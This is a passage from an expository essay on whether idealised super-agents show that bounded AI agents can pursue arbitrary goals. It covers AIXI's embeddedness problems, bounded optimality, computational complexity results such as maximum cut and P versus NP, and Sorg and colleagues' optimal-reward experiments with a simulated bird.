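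AIXI also has no way to represent itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. As a result, AIXI might drop an anvil on itself, to use the stock example mentioned in *intuitive explanation of aixi*, a post on the Alignment Forum. This is partly because AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. So, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, its hypotheses don't include a world that contains another AIXI.

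Researchers have proposed several repairs. The most direct is to have AIXI predict its own actions the way it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this version can fail to learn even a world in which each percept copies the last action, if an adversary picks the actions. They don't know whether it would also fail when it picks its own actions. They prefer a version whose hypotheses include machines with access to a "reflective oracle", a device that lets agents of this kind reason about one another. This version still has no limit on its computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that Meulemans and colleagues have recently extended the theory to agents embedded in a world with other universal agents.

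AIXI's position outside the world does little harm for Armstrong's purposes, because the planner is supposed to be outside. His alternative planner, modelled on Laplace's demon, is a supercomputer "outside the universe" that knows the laws of physics and calculates what will happen. The agent that the planner designs is an ordinary bounded program, and AIXI can represent a computable world containing such a program. The anvil matters more for the agent itself, because a planner that assumed nothing in the world could damage the agent's computer might choose a design that took no care of its hardware.

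The simplest remedy for all these problems is a planner that scores what happens in the world instead of a reward signal, and that knows how probable each possible environment is. It then has nothing to learn, and it can use its unlimited computing power to try every design. Hutter points out that when the environment is known, and there are finitely many actions, percepts and steps, one can find the best policy just by checking every possible behaviour. He adds that this is unremarkable, because the unrealistic assumption of a known environment has made the problem trivial. Step 3 of Armstrong's argument therefore requires the super-agent to do only an exhaustive search, though no physical process could carry it out.

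### Choosing the best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality states exactly what this search looks for. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a program π on a machine M is

V(π) = Σ P(E) · u(history of E when M runs π)

where the sum is over all the environments E that the agent might face, P(E) is the probability of each, and u is the utility function. The bounded-optimal program is

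π* = argmax V(π), over all π in L(M)

where L(M), as before, is the finite set of programs that M can run. The planner takes the first program, simulates the machine running it in the first environment, and records the complete history of what happens. It scores the history with u, multiplies the score by the probability of the environment, does the same for all the other environments, and adds up the results. Then it moves on to the next program. When it has been through them all, it keeps the one with the highest total.

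The planner judges programs by what they do on the machine, including how long they take, so the chess program that finds the right move far too late is a bad one. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function *feasible* for a machine if some program produces its outputs at the right times. This is a stricter requirement than being computable, and the ideal function for chess meets only the weaker one.

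Because L(M) is finite, at least one program must have the highest score, however many programs there are. An 8-megabyte computer has 2²⁶ bits of memory, about 67 million, so it can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Limits are helpful here because they guarantee a best choice even in the case of the button. The immortal agent had no best policy, but among finitely many programs that press the button, at least one presses it latest.

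This holds whether the scores are high or low. An example from Russell and Subramanian shows how time pressure can keep even the best score low. An agent must act at a deadline, which arrives at an unpredictable moment within ten seconds. Its three procedures for choosing an action take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and acting on their answers gives expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. It can run them one after another, and when time runs out it uses the best answer it has.

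If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment, running all three procedures from fastest to slowest has a value of 0.25. At half of the possible deadlines, only the 2-second procedure has finished, which contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. At another 30 per cent, the 5-second procedure has finished too, which contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. There is never time for the slowest one. Running only the 5-second procedure also gives 0.25, and running only the 7-second procedure gives 0.21. A super-agent that checked every possible sequence would find none better than 0.25, although a machine that could run the slowest procedure instantly would score 0.7.

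The same is true of other engineering. A designer with unlimited skill could find the best possible heat engine to run between boiling water and melting ice, but that engine would still convert at most about 27 per cent of the heat into work.

### An agent that its world computes

Russell and Subramanian treat the machine as separate from the environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation. In their framework, the environment itself carries out the agent's computation, and it can also alter or destroy the agent. The optimal agent is

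π* = argmax V(π₁), over all π₁ of at most l bits

where the value of a history of agent states is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here π₁ is the agent's starting program, and πₜ is the state of the agent's part of the world at time t. The sum is over all possible next states, and ρ gives the probability of each, given what has happened so far. The utility function u gives the history up to time t a score between 0 and 1. The weight on time t is γₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The formula adds the weighted utility at each possible next state to the value of everything after it, and averages the results by probability.

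This formula contains no actions, because an action is just one of the things that happen when the world runs the program. Orseau and Ring say that the only genuine choice is made by whoever writes π₁, before the interaction begins. They have programmers in mind, but Armstrong's planner would have the same role.

The definition contains no time limit either, since the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. It does need a limit on the length of the starting program. Without one, the best program might be infinitely long, because a longer program could always include more advice about what to do. Orseau and Ring describe this limit, l, as the largest number of bits that programmers are willing to write. It applies only at the start, and the agent can grow afterwards if the environment allows.

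Earlier in the paper, they define a simpler optimal agent that has limited time and memory but runs on its own computer. They note in a footnote that this definition is uncomputable but its solution is a computable agent. The definition is uncomputable because working out V involves a universal mixture of environments like AIXI's, while the resulting program is just a finite string of bits. This expresses Armstrong's point about the impossible designer mathematically.

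Orseau and Ring give the example of a world that is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells. One pattern inside the square is its "heart", and the utility is 1 at every moment the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. They say that this agent may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently, "provided l is large enough". The condition is important because if l leaves room only for the heart, the best agent is an undefended heart, which lasts until a glider hits it.

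An environment can also be set up so that particular programs fail. Orseau and Ring note that once the agent's code is part of the environment, for every agent there is an environment that always gives it zero reward and every other agent the maximum. A planner who knew about such an environment would submit a different program. But an environment could give zero reward to every program of at most l bits. There would still be a best program by definition, and it would score zero like all the others.

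In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter grant that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded in a world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because the model assumes so little. Assuming little is an advantage for Armstrong's purposes, because it lets the definition apply to almost any world and any goal. But the definition picks out a best agent in every world, including worlds where all agents fail, so it can't be evidence that the best agent is good.

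### A lock with a ten-bit code

A small example shows that the best program may be useless, or may succeed without being intelligent. A lock opens with a ten-bit code, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes. The agent gets one attempt, and the goal is scored 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. The planner knows the code and has to choose a program for a machine that turns each program into a single ten-bit guess.

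Suppose that programs are 3 bits long. Then there are only eight programs, which can name at most eight of the 1,024 codes. If the right code isn't one of those eight, every program scores zero and all eight tie for best. The planner knows exactly how to open the lock, but it can't fit this knowledge into the agent. If the locksmith chose the code by tossing coins, the chance that any 3-bit program opens the lock is 8 in 1,024, or less than 1 per cent. (A machine that could toss coins of its own would have an expected score of 1 in 1,024, which is hardly an improvement.)

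These figures depend on the machine as well as the program. A machine with the right code wired into it could open the lock with a 3-bit program, or with no program at all. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that this problem is general because hardware determines what software does. A claim about how well software performs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the hardware that interprets the software. If the planner can choose the machine, the size limit has to include the information in the machine's wiring. Otherwise, the planner can avoid the limit by moving information from the program into the wiring.

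Now suppose programs are 10 bits long and the machine prints the program as its guess. There are 1,024 programs, one for each code, and the planner chooses the one that matches. That program opens the lock and scores 1, the highest possible score, yet it is no more intelligent than a slip of paper with the code written on it. It does better than AIXI would, because AIXI would start without the code and have to guess. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same observation about the real world, where agents that start with considerable knowledge of Earth outperform AIXI. It adds that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car that AIXI operated.

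Under Armstrong's definition, an AI must achieve its goals "in varied and general situations", which the program with the stored code doesn't do. But he asks the super-agent for the design that is most effective *in our world*, and that design can be an unintelligent program.

The same point applies beyond locks. Suppose the planner is Laplace's demon in a deterministic world, and the agent chooses between eight actions every second. The demon can calculate the best action for every moment in advance and write down the full list. At 3 bits per action, instructions for a year take about 95 million bits, or 12 megabytes. An agent that followed this script would look extraordinarily competent, but it would do no thinking. If even one fact the demon had relied on were different, the script might be worthless.

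The best agent will be intelligent, then, only if the planner can't settle everything beforehand. Russell and Subramanian's definition allows for this, because an agent's score can be averaged over many environments, weighted by their probabilities P(E). Suppose that after the planner has handed over its program, someone resets the lock to a random code before every attempt. A stored code works once in 1,024 attempts on average. If the agent has no other information, every other program does equally badly, on a machine of any size. Hutter describes a similar case in which the agent can keep trying. If one answer out of N is right and nothing distinguishes it, any agent may have to make N − 1 mistakes before finding it. He doesn't regard this as a defect of AIXI, because no unbiased agent could do better.

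The agent can improve on these odds only if there are clues. Suppose a notice beside the lock displays a string of bits that determines the code. If the string is 20 bits long, the planner can store a table that lists the right code for every possible notice. The table takes about 10 million bits, which fits on any laptop, and once again the agent only has to look up the answer. If the string is 100 bits long, the table would take more than 10³¹ bits, so the agent has to calculate the code from the notice instead. A limit on memory therefore helps Armstrong's argument here, because it rules out the lookup tables that would otherwise make intelligence unnecessary.

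Even so, the planner may be able to work out the rule itself. If the code is always the sum of the first ten and last ten bits of the notice (dropping any carry), the planner can discover this and store the rule in a very short program. The agent would then add two numbers without knowing why. The agent has to work out the connection between notice and code for itself only if that connection varies too. The notices could be riddles by different authors, some in languages that the planner couldn't predict. As the situations become more varied, the planner can prepare for less and the agent has to work out more. Bennett similarly thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a system adapts, and he points out that even a lookup table can make accurate predictions with enough examples.

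However, a more demanding task doesn't guarantee a more capable agent. If the notices are hard enough and the machine is small enough, the best program may be one that ignores them and guesses. A notice can also contain all the information the agent needs and still be useless to it, because the agent lacks the time to work it out, even if the planner could do so easily. Hutter gives the example of messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used system that is secure only as long as nobody can factorise a certain large number. AIXI can read such a message easily, because the public key determines the factors and AIXI has unlimited computation. AIXItl could read it in theory, but Hutter notes that no practical amount of time would be enough.

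### The missing premise

Let θ be the lowest score that counts as pursuing G effectively. Then the following two statements are equivalent:

Some program π in L(M) has V(π) ≥ θ.

The best program π* has V(π*) ≥ θ.

Some program reaches the threshold if and only if the best program does. A defender of the orthogonality thesis has to show that some program reaches it, for the goal G and some machine M that our world allows. For the super-agent to succeed, the best program must reach it. Because these two claims are equivalent, imagining the super-agent gives us no new reason to believe that an effective agent exists. Anyone who doubts that some bounded agent can pursue G effectively should also doubt that the super-agent could design one.

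Armstrong's argument does prove that, for any finite set of designs and any goal that gives each design a definite score, there is a best design. The fact that the only designer who could find it is impossible does not make the design itself impossible. This answers someone who rejects the paperclip maximiser merely because nobody could work out how to make one. Armstrong includes the necessary condition when he writes that the agent can exist "if the super-agent can succeed".

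The argument does not support the claim that the super-agent can succeed for every goal the thesis covers, which requires the best score always to be high enough. Armstrong infers this from the super-agent's vast intelligence, but that intelligence determines only how reliably it finds the best design. How good that design is depends on the goal, the machine and the environments. In a separate appeal to plausibility, Armstrong lists claims that someone who denies the thesis would have to accept, and says that they all seem extraordinarily strong.

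People have finite brains and run factories that make millions of paperclips, which is direct evidence that a bounded system can score well on paperclips, whatever its reasons for making them. There is no such evidence for Yudkowsky's goal of making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero. That goal can be stated briefly and without reference to the agent's mind, but the best bounded agent for it might do no better than chance.

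## How much of a goal limited computation can achieve

Yudkowsky writes, "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." On this view, an agent can be effective at making paperclips, but not at forcing his hash of the universe to zero. So what a bounded agent can achieve depends on how much computation it takes to find good actions. Computer scientists have studied this kind of question for half a century, and their results suggest that tractability comes in degrees and depends on more than the goal.

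### Easy to check, hard to reach

SHA-512, the function in Yudkowsky's example, converts any file into a string of 512 bits. Changing one letter of the file scrambles the whole string. In his example, the file describes the quantum state of the universe, which no agent could measure or control, but the goal is out of reach even without that obstacle. Suppose the agent only has to write a file, with any contents, that SHA-512 converts into 512 zeros. It knows exactly how the function works and can check an attempt in about a microsecond. Yet nobody has published a method for an ordinary computer that is much faster than trying one file after another. Each attempt has about a 1 in 10¹⁵⁴ chance of success. A machine that made 10²⁴ attempts a second would need about 10¹³⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

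Easier versions of the goal are achievable. Finding a file whose hash starts with 20 zeros takes about a million attempts, and each further zero doubles the work. Bitcoin miners compete at a similar task, using a related function called SHA-256. With warehouses full of specialised chips, together they find a hash that starts with more than 70 zeros about every ten minutes, which is still far short of 512.

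Many everyday tasks are also hard to do but easy to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in a fraction of a second by looking up 44,850 friendships. But three billion users can form more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all.

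The *P versus NP* question is whether this gap exists in general. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that the converse is false, but the question was still open as of 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. In November, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had proved that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Many experts had seen proving this as a step towards resolving P versus NP, but it is unclear whether the new proofs help.

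If P equals NP, then whenever a computer can quickly check that a plan of reasonable length would achieve a goal, it can also find such a plan in polynomial time. Far more goals would then be tractable in theory than anyone now knows how to achieve, though a polynomial running time such as n¹⁰⁰ would be too slow to be useful. If P does not equal NP, then for some goals a computer can easily check whether a plan would work, but no efficient method always finds one that does.

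### Getting most of a goal

An agent that can't find the best plan may still find a good one. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms so that as many feuding pairs as possible are separated. This is an example of the *maximum cut* problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so as to cut as many links as possible. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would provide an efficient method for every problem in NP.

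Say the best division of a particular guest list separates 1,000 feuding pairs. A host who tossed a coin for each guest would separate each pair half of the time, and so would get at least 500 on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an efficient method that guarantees 878 on average. It has three steps:

1. Represent each guest by an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, with all the arrows starting from the same point.
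2. Give each feuding pair a score of (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between their arrows. The score is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A technique called semidefinite programming efficiently finds the arrows with the highest total score, to any accuracy one needs.
3. Slice the space in half at random through the starting point, and send the guests on one side of the slice to one room and the rest to the other.

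The highest total score is at least 1,000, because one could copy the best division by pointing the arrows for one room up and the arrows for the other room down. The random slice separates two arrows at an angle θ with probability θ/180°, which is always at least 0.878 times the pair's score. The ratio is lowest at an angle of about 134°, where the probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845. The method therefore separates at least 0.878 × 1,000 = 878 pairs on average.

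No efficient method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. This follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and an OpenAI system proved in October 2026. It concerns equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock with p hours. When p is large enough and some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1 per cent, according to a summary by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz in Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*.

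Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the result shows it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming on many optimisation problems. He also quotes Moshkovitz as observing that OpenAI released separate proofs for maximum cut and similar problems that don't depend on the conjecture. So an efficient method that always separated 880 of the host's 1,000 pairs could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

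The share of a goal that a bounded agent can be sure of achieving therefore varies greatly from one goal to another. With the guests, efficient computation guarantees 878 pairs when 1,000 are possible. With 1,000 of Khot's equations, it can't guarantee even 10, even when 990 of them can be satisfied. Both goals are short, consistent and easy to check, so none of Armstrong's exceptions applies to either. The host's agent counts as effective if 870 pairs are enough, but if the standard is 900, nobody can promise that an efficient agent will meet it.

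### What worst-case results leave open

NP-hardness is a claim about all possible inputs. Unless P equals NP, every efficient method fails to find the best division for some guest lists. This doesn't rule out an efficient method for any single list, because a short program can just print the best division for that list. An unbounded planner who knew the guest list could give the agent that program, as it could with the lock whose code it knew. The difficulty returns when the agent must handle more lists than the planner could store.

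Even then, the cases that come up in practice may be much easier than the worst. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places, is also NP-hard. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003 that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so further searching could shorten the tour by less than a hundredth of one per cent. A paperclip company planning its deliveries would have had no reason to wait for proof that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest, which took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine.

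Another example is SAT, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams of MIT said that people solve SAT all the time in practice, particularly to verify hardware and software. But he knew of no method that takes significantly fewer than 2ⁿ steps for n variables in the worst case.

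Worst-case theory can also change without much effect on practice. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that 3SAT, a restricted version of the problem, takes time exponential in n. Aaronson reports that an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. For a million variables, √log n is only about 3.7, so the exponent is still in the hundreds of thousands. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of this algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use. He adds that we are running out of real-world problems, other than breaking codes, that would require P to equal NP.

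Codes are an exception because cryptographers look for problems whose *typical* cases are hard, not just some of them. Yudkowsky's example uses SHA-512, which comes from cryptography, so it is harder than most goals that are merely NP-hard. An agent that wants paperclips will meet many NP-hard problems in scheduling and transport, but it can usually settle for good solutions.

### When the agent can't see everything

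Dividing guests is a single decision, but most agents make a series of decisions and see only part of what is going on, which can make planning much harder.

An agent that always knows the state of its world can plan backwards. It first works out the best action in each state at the last step, then uses those results to work out the best action in each state at the step before, and so on. With 1,000 possible states, 10 actions and 20 steps remaining, the calculation takes about 200 million elementary operations, which a laptop can do in under a second.

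If the agent can't see the state and gets only a yes-or-no signal after each step, its best action may depend on every signal so far. Over 20 steps, it might have to respond to about a million different sequences of signals. Even with only two actions, there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible plans.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this difference isn't just a weakness of the obvious method. Planning in a fully observed world of this kind is in P. When the agent sees only part of the state and has a limited number of steps, even deciding whether some plan reaches a given score is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and is probably larger, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in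 1999 that without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in general whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

These are also worst-case results, and the favourable result for full observation applies only when the states are few enough to list. A world with 300 yes-or-no features has 2³⁰⁰ states, far too many to list. Still, a goal's tractability clearly depends on what the agent can observe. Getting an engine running may be easy for a mechanic with a diagnostic computer and very hard for one who can only listen, and a better instrument might help the second mechanic more than a faster brain.

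### A universal solver

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have known of a single method that solves every problem whose answers one can check, and does so almost as fast as possible in one sense. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, attribute it to Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff. One version runs all possible programs side by side. Each program gets a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of its length, and the method checks whatever the programs output until an answer passes. Let A be the best program for a particular kind of problem, ℓ(A) its length in bits, and T_A(x) the time it takes on a particular instance x. The universal solver U then takes at most

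T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x)

The factor 2^ℓ(A) is the same for every instance, however large. This single design therefore works for every checkable goal, which is more than the orthogonality thesis asks for. The drawback is the size of the factor. The following times are for a specialised program that takes a thousandth of a second:

| Length of the specialised program | Factor | Limit on the universal solver's time |
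|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 35 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | about 10²⁴⁰⁸ | about 10²³⁹⁸ years |

A kilobyte is about a page of text with few words on it, and most useful programs are much longer.

An agent can reduce the factor by learning. Solomonoff observed that someone with experience can describe a new solution more briefly by reusing parts of old ones. If experience supplies 30 of the 40 bits in the table's second row, the limit falls from 35 years to one second. Achille and Soatto prove more generally that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the agent's training data share with the solution. They also prove that a system with no penalty for taking time can solve everything by brute force, without learning.

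An agent's experience makes some goals easier for it than others, even when the goals are equally tractable. An agent that has spent years in metalworking will find it easier to make paperclips than to pursue an equally tractable goal unrelated to its past. This doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis, which covers all possible agents, including, for any given goal, agents whose past suits it.

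Universal search also has to test its candidates before it commits to one. A program looking for a mathematical proof can do this, because a failed attempt only wastes time. But an agent running a steelworks can't try a trillion ways of running it and keep the one that makes the most wire, so it has to predict what its actions will do.

### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* proves that an agent can't be good at many multi-step goals without learning how its world works. The theorem concerns the bounded goal-conditioned agents defined earlier, which achieve every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance of success. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who knows only how the agent chooses its actions, given its history and goal, can calculate an estimate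 P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The theorem requires a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The next state must depend only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, so the agent can recover from any mistake. The agent must see the complete state and choose its actions without randomness. Its goals must include sequences of at least two sub-goals, and δ must be less than 1.

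The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever sometimes jams, and the agent is asked to achieve either "the lever jams at most 30 times in the next 100 pulls" or "it jams more than 30 times", with a different first move for each. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. Repeating the question with 31, 32 and so on in place of 30 shows where the agent switches, which gives the probability of a jam.

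If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. At depth 10,001, it is within 0.0075. Even an agent with a δ of 0.9, which may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, must contain an estimate within about 0.022 of the truth at that depth. But if P is 1 in 10,000, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the allowed error is about 15 times P, so the agent may contain almost no information about such rare events.

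The theorem doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. A second theorem in the same paper shows that such an agent can perform perfectly even though its choices give no information about the probabilities. The paper's experiments used agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the first theorem's conditions. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals.

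This result counts partly against the orthogonality thesis, because an agent that can pursue a wide range of long-term goals must be at least as hard to produce as an accurate model of its world, and in some domains nobody can learn such a model. But a good model is useful for any goal. An agent that knows how steel behaves can plan for paperclips or staples, so the difficulty of learning the model doesn't favour either goal. The theorem also applies only to agents that are good at many goals, so an agent that makes only paperclips could manage with a less complete model.

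Having a model does not make a goal tractable, because an agent has to search for good actions as well as predict their results. SHA-512 is an extreme case. Its specification is public, so anyone can predict its output perfectly, but that doesn't help anyone find a file that hashes to zero.

### Worlds that defeat a chosen agent

All these results assume that a problem, such as a guest list, stays the same whichever agent tries to solve it. The assumption fails in the hostile environments that Orseau and Ring describe, which give one chosen agent nothing and every other agent the maximum. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run. These environments also rule out a guarantee like the universal solver's, which holds up to a constant factor, because the chosen agent gets nothing however long it computes.

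Calling the goal intractable in such a world would be odd, because it is trivial for everybody else. The agent fails because of what it is, and a better plan or a more accurate model would not help.

A milder version of the problem is realistic, because others can treat agents differently according to their motives. Yudkowsky's aliens might pay humans for paperclips but destroy any machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake. The machine would then do worse than the paid workers, although it understood paperclips just as well. This wouldn't refute his strong form of the thesis, which is about the difficulty of the agent's thinking, but it would affect how many paperclips the machine made.

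### Equal cost for equally tractable goals

So far, the limits on computation have been the same for an agent that wants paperclips as for one that makes them for money. Both have to solve the same scheduling problems, and both need to know how steel behaves. Let C(G, θ) be the least computation with which anybody could find actions that score at least θ on the goal G, whatever their reason for trying. Let F(G, θ) be the least that an agent needs to do equally well when G is its final goal. The strong form of the thesis requires

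F(G, θ) ≈ C(G, θ)

for every goal that the thesis covers. If staples are exactly as hard to make as paperclips, an agent that wants staples should need no more computation than one that wants paperclips. The same should be true of an equally tractable goal that people would admire.

The results on maximum cut, partial observation and universal search concern C. They leave open whether F is larger, and whether it is larger for some goals than for others. Yudkowsky describes one way this could happen. An agent might be able to keep wanting paperclips only if it had a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and the defect might also make it worse at planning. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay wouldn't need the defect, so the strong form would be false even though paperclips are easy to make.

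Part of Yudkowsky's case for equal difficulty rests on mathematical descriptions of agents with enormous resources, which work for any utility function. He knows of no reason why people could make them efficient for one tractable goal but not for another. By early 2017, the most advanced designs for agents that can reason about themselves needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. For a size of 10, a doubly exponential function such as 2^(2ⁿ) is about 10³⁰⁸, far beyond what a bounded agent could run.

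He is right that a critic should explain why some goals would be harder to achieve. But the fact that a formula that assumes unlimited computation treats goals equally is weak evidence about bounded agents. An agent with unlimited computation can solve both maximum cut and Khot's equations perfectly by trying every possibility. With limited computation, the guarantee is 878 out of 1,000 for maximum cut and less than 10 out of 990 for Khot's equations. These goals differ in C, so they don't contradict the strong form, but they show that a limit on computation can make one goal much harder than another, even when an unbounded agent can achieve both perfectly.

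Yudkowsky's comparison with paid workers is better evidence because the workers are themselves resource-bounded. People who would make paperclips for money already have the knowledge and planning ability the task requires. It remains uncertain whether an agent could want the paperclips for their own sake without losing any of that ability.

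## Why the best bounded agent may hold a different goal from its designer's

An agent that has the same goal as its designer can be worse at achieving it than an agent with a different goal. Researchers have shown this in simulations where the designer cares only about how many worms a bird eats, but can choose what the bird cares about. The birds that ate the most worms cared mostly about novelty.

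### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, a single reward function usually has two uses. The designer judges the agent by it, and the agent chooses its actions by it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), separate these uses. Their *optimal reward problem* is to find the internal reward that makes the agent do best by the designer's standard:

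r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

Here r is a reward function the agent could use internally, and R is the set of reward functions the designer can choose from. The history h is what happens when the agent acts on r in some environment, F(h) is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The internal reward affects the score only through the agent's behaviour, so the designer has no reason to prefer an r that resembles F.

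If R includes the designer's own reward, the best internal reward can't do worse than that one. This is true by definition. Whether another reward does *better* depends on the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compare six types of agent:

| | Settings fixed in advance | Best settings within the limits | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
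| Agent uses the designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Agent uses the best internal reward | D | E | F |

The settings are everything about the agent except its reward, such as how many steps ahead it plans. Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more options, so performance can only stay the same or improve:

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F

A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F

B ≤ E

Sorg and colleagues add two conjectures, which don't follow from the definitions. The first is that in many environments E does strictly better than B, so a designer who has already found the best settings can still gain by giving the agent a different goal. The second is that this gain disappears for unbounded agents, because they can already maximise the designer's reward. The paper states this conjecture for E and F, but the reasoning fits C and F, and Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), states an equivalent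 of the C and F version. Finding B and E is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D.

### The bird and the worms

The first experiment uses a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the whole grid but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, all the bird's plans look equally worthless and it moves at random.

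Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty reward for an action is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. It is 0.5 after two steps and 0.98 after fifty. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the mixture that led the bird to eat the most worms.

At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so its reward makes no difference. From depth 8 onwards it can foresee reaching the worm from anywhere in the grid, so wanting only worms is optimal, as the second conjecture predicts. The best mixture helped at the depths in between, most of all in the middle of the range. In some cases, a bird with the best mixture did at least as well as one that wanted only worms and planned two steps further ahead.

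In the second experiment the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it sees a worm only when they are on the same square. Sorg and colleagues ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials:

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's own goal | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | fewer than 2 |
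| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | – | – | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird that wanted only worms did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. This happened because it predicts the result of an action by counting what happened when it took that action before, and it treats what it can see now as a complete description of the world. Until it has eaten, it knows of no way to get a reward, so it wanders at random. Once it eventually finds a worm by luck and eats it, the only route to food in its model is to return to the end of that corridor.

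But the new worm is always in a different corridor and stays there until the bird eats it, so the bird keeps returning to a place where there can't be a worm. Each empty visit lowers its estimate of the chance of finding one there, but never to zero. After one success and 99 failures, it still expects a worm one time in a hundred, and it expects nothing from places where it has never found food. Singh and colleagues, who ran the same test with lives of 10,000 steps, describe the model as "hallucinating" food. Their bird ate 1.1 worms on average. A bird that moves at random does better because it doesn't get stuck returning to an empty place.

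The bird avoids this problem if it is also rewarded for novelty. It then earns little by returning to the corridor it has just left and more by visiting one it has neglected, so it searches all three in turn. Its model is still just as wrong, and Sorg explains that the novelty reward needs a large weight to outweigh the model's false predictions. The bird also still needs some reward for eating, or it would eat a worm only by accident.

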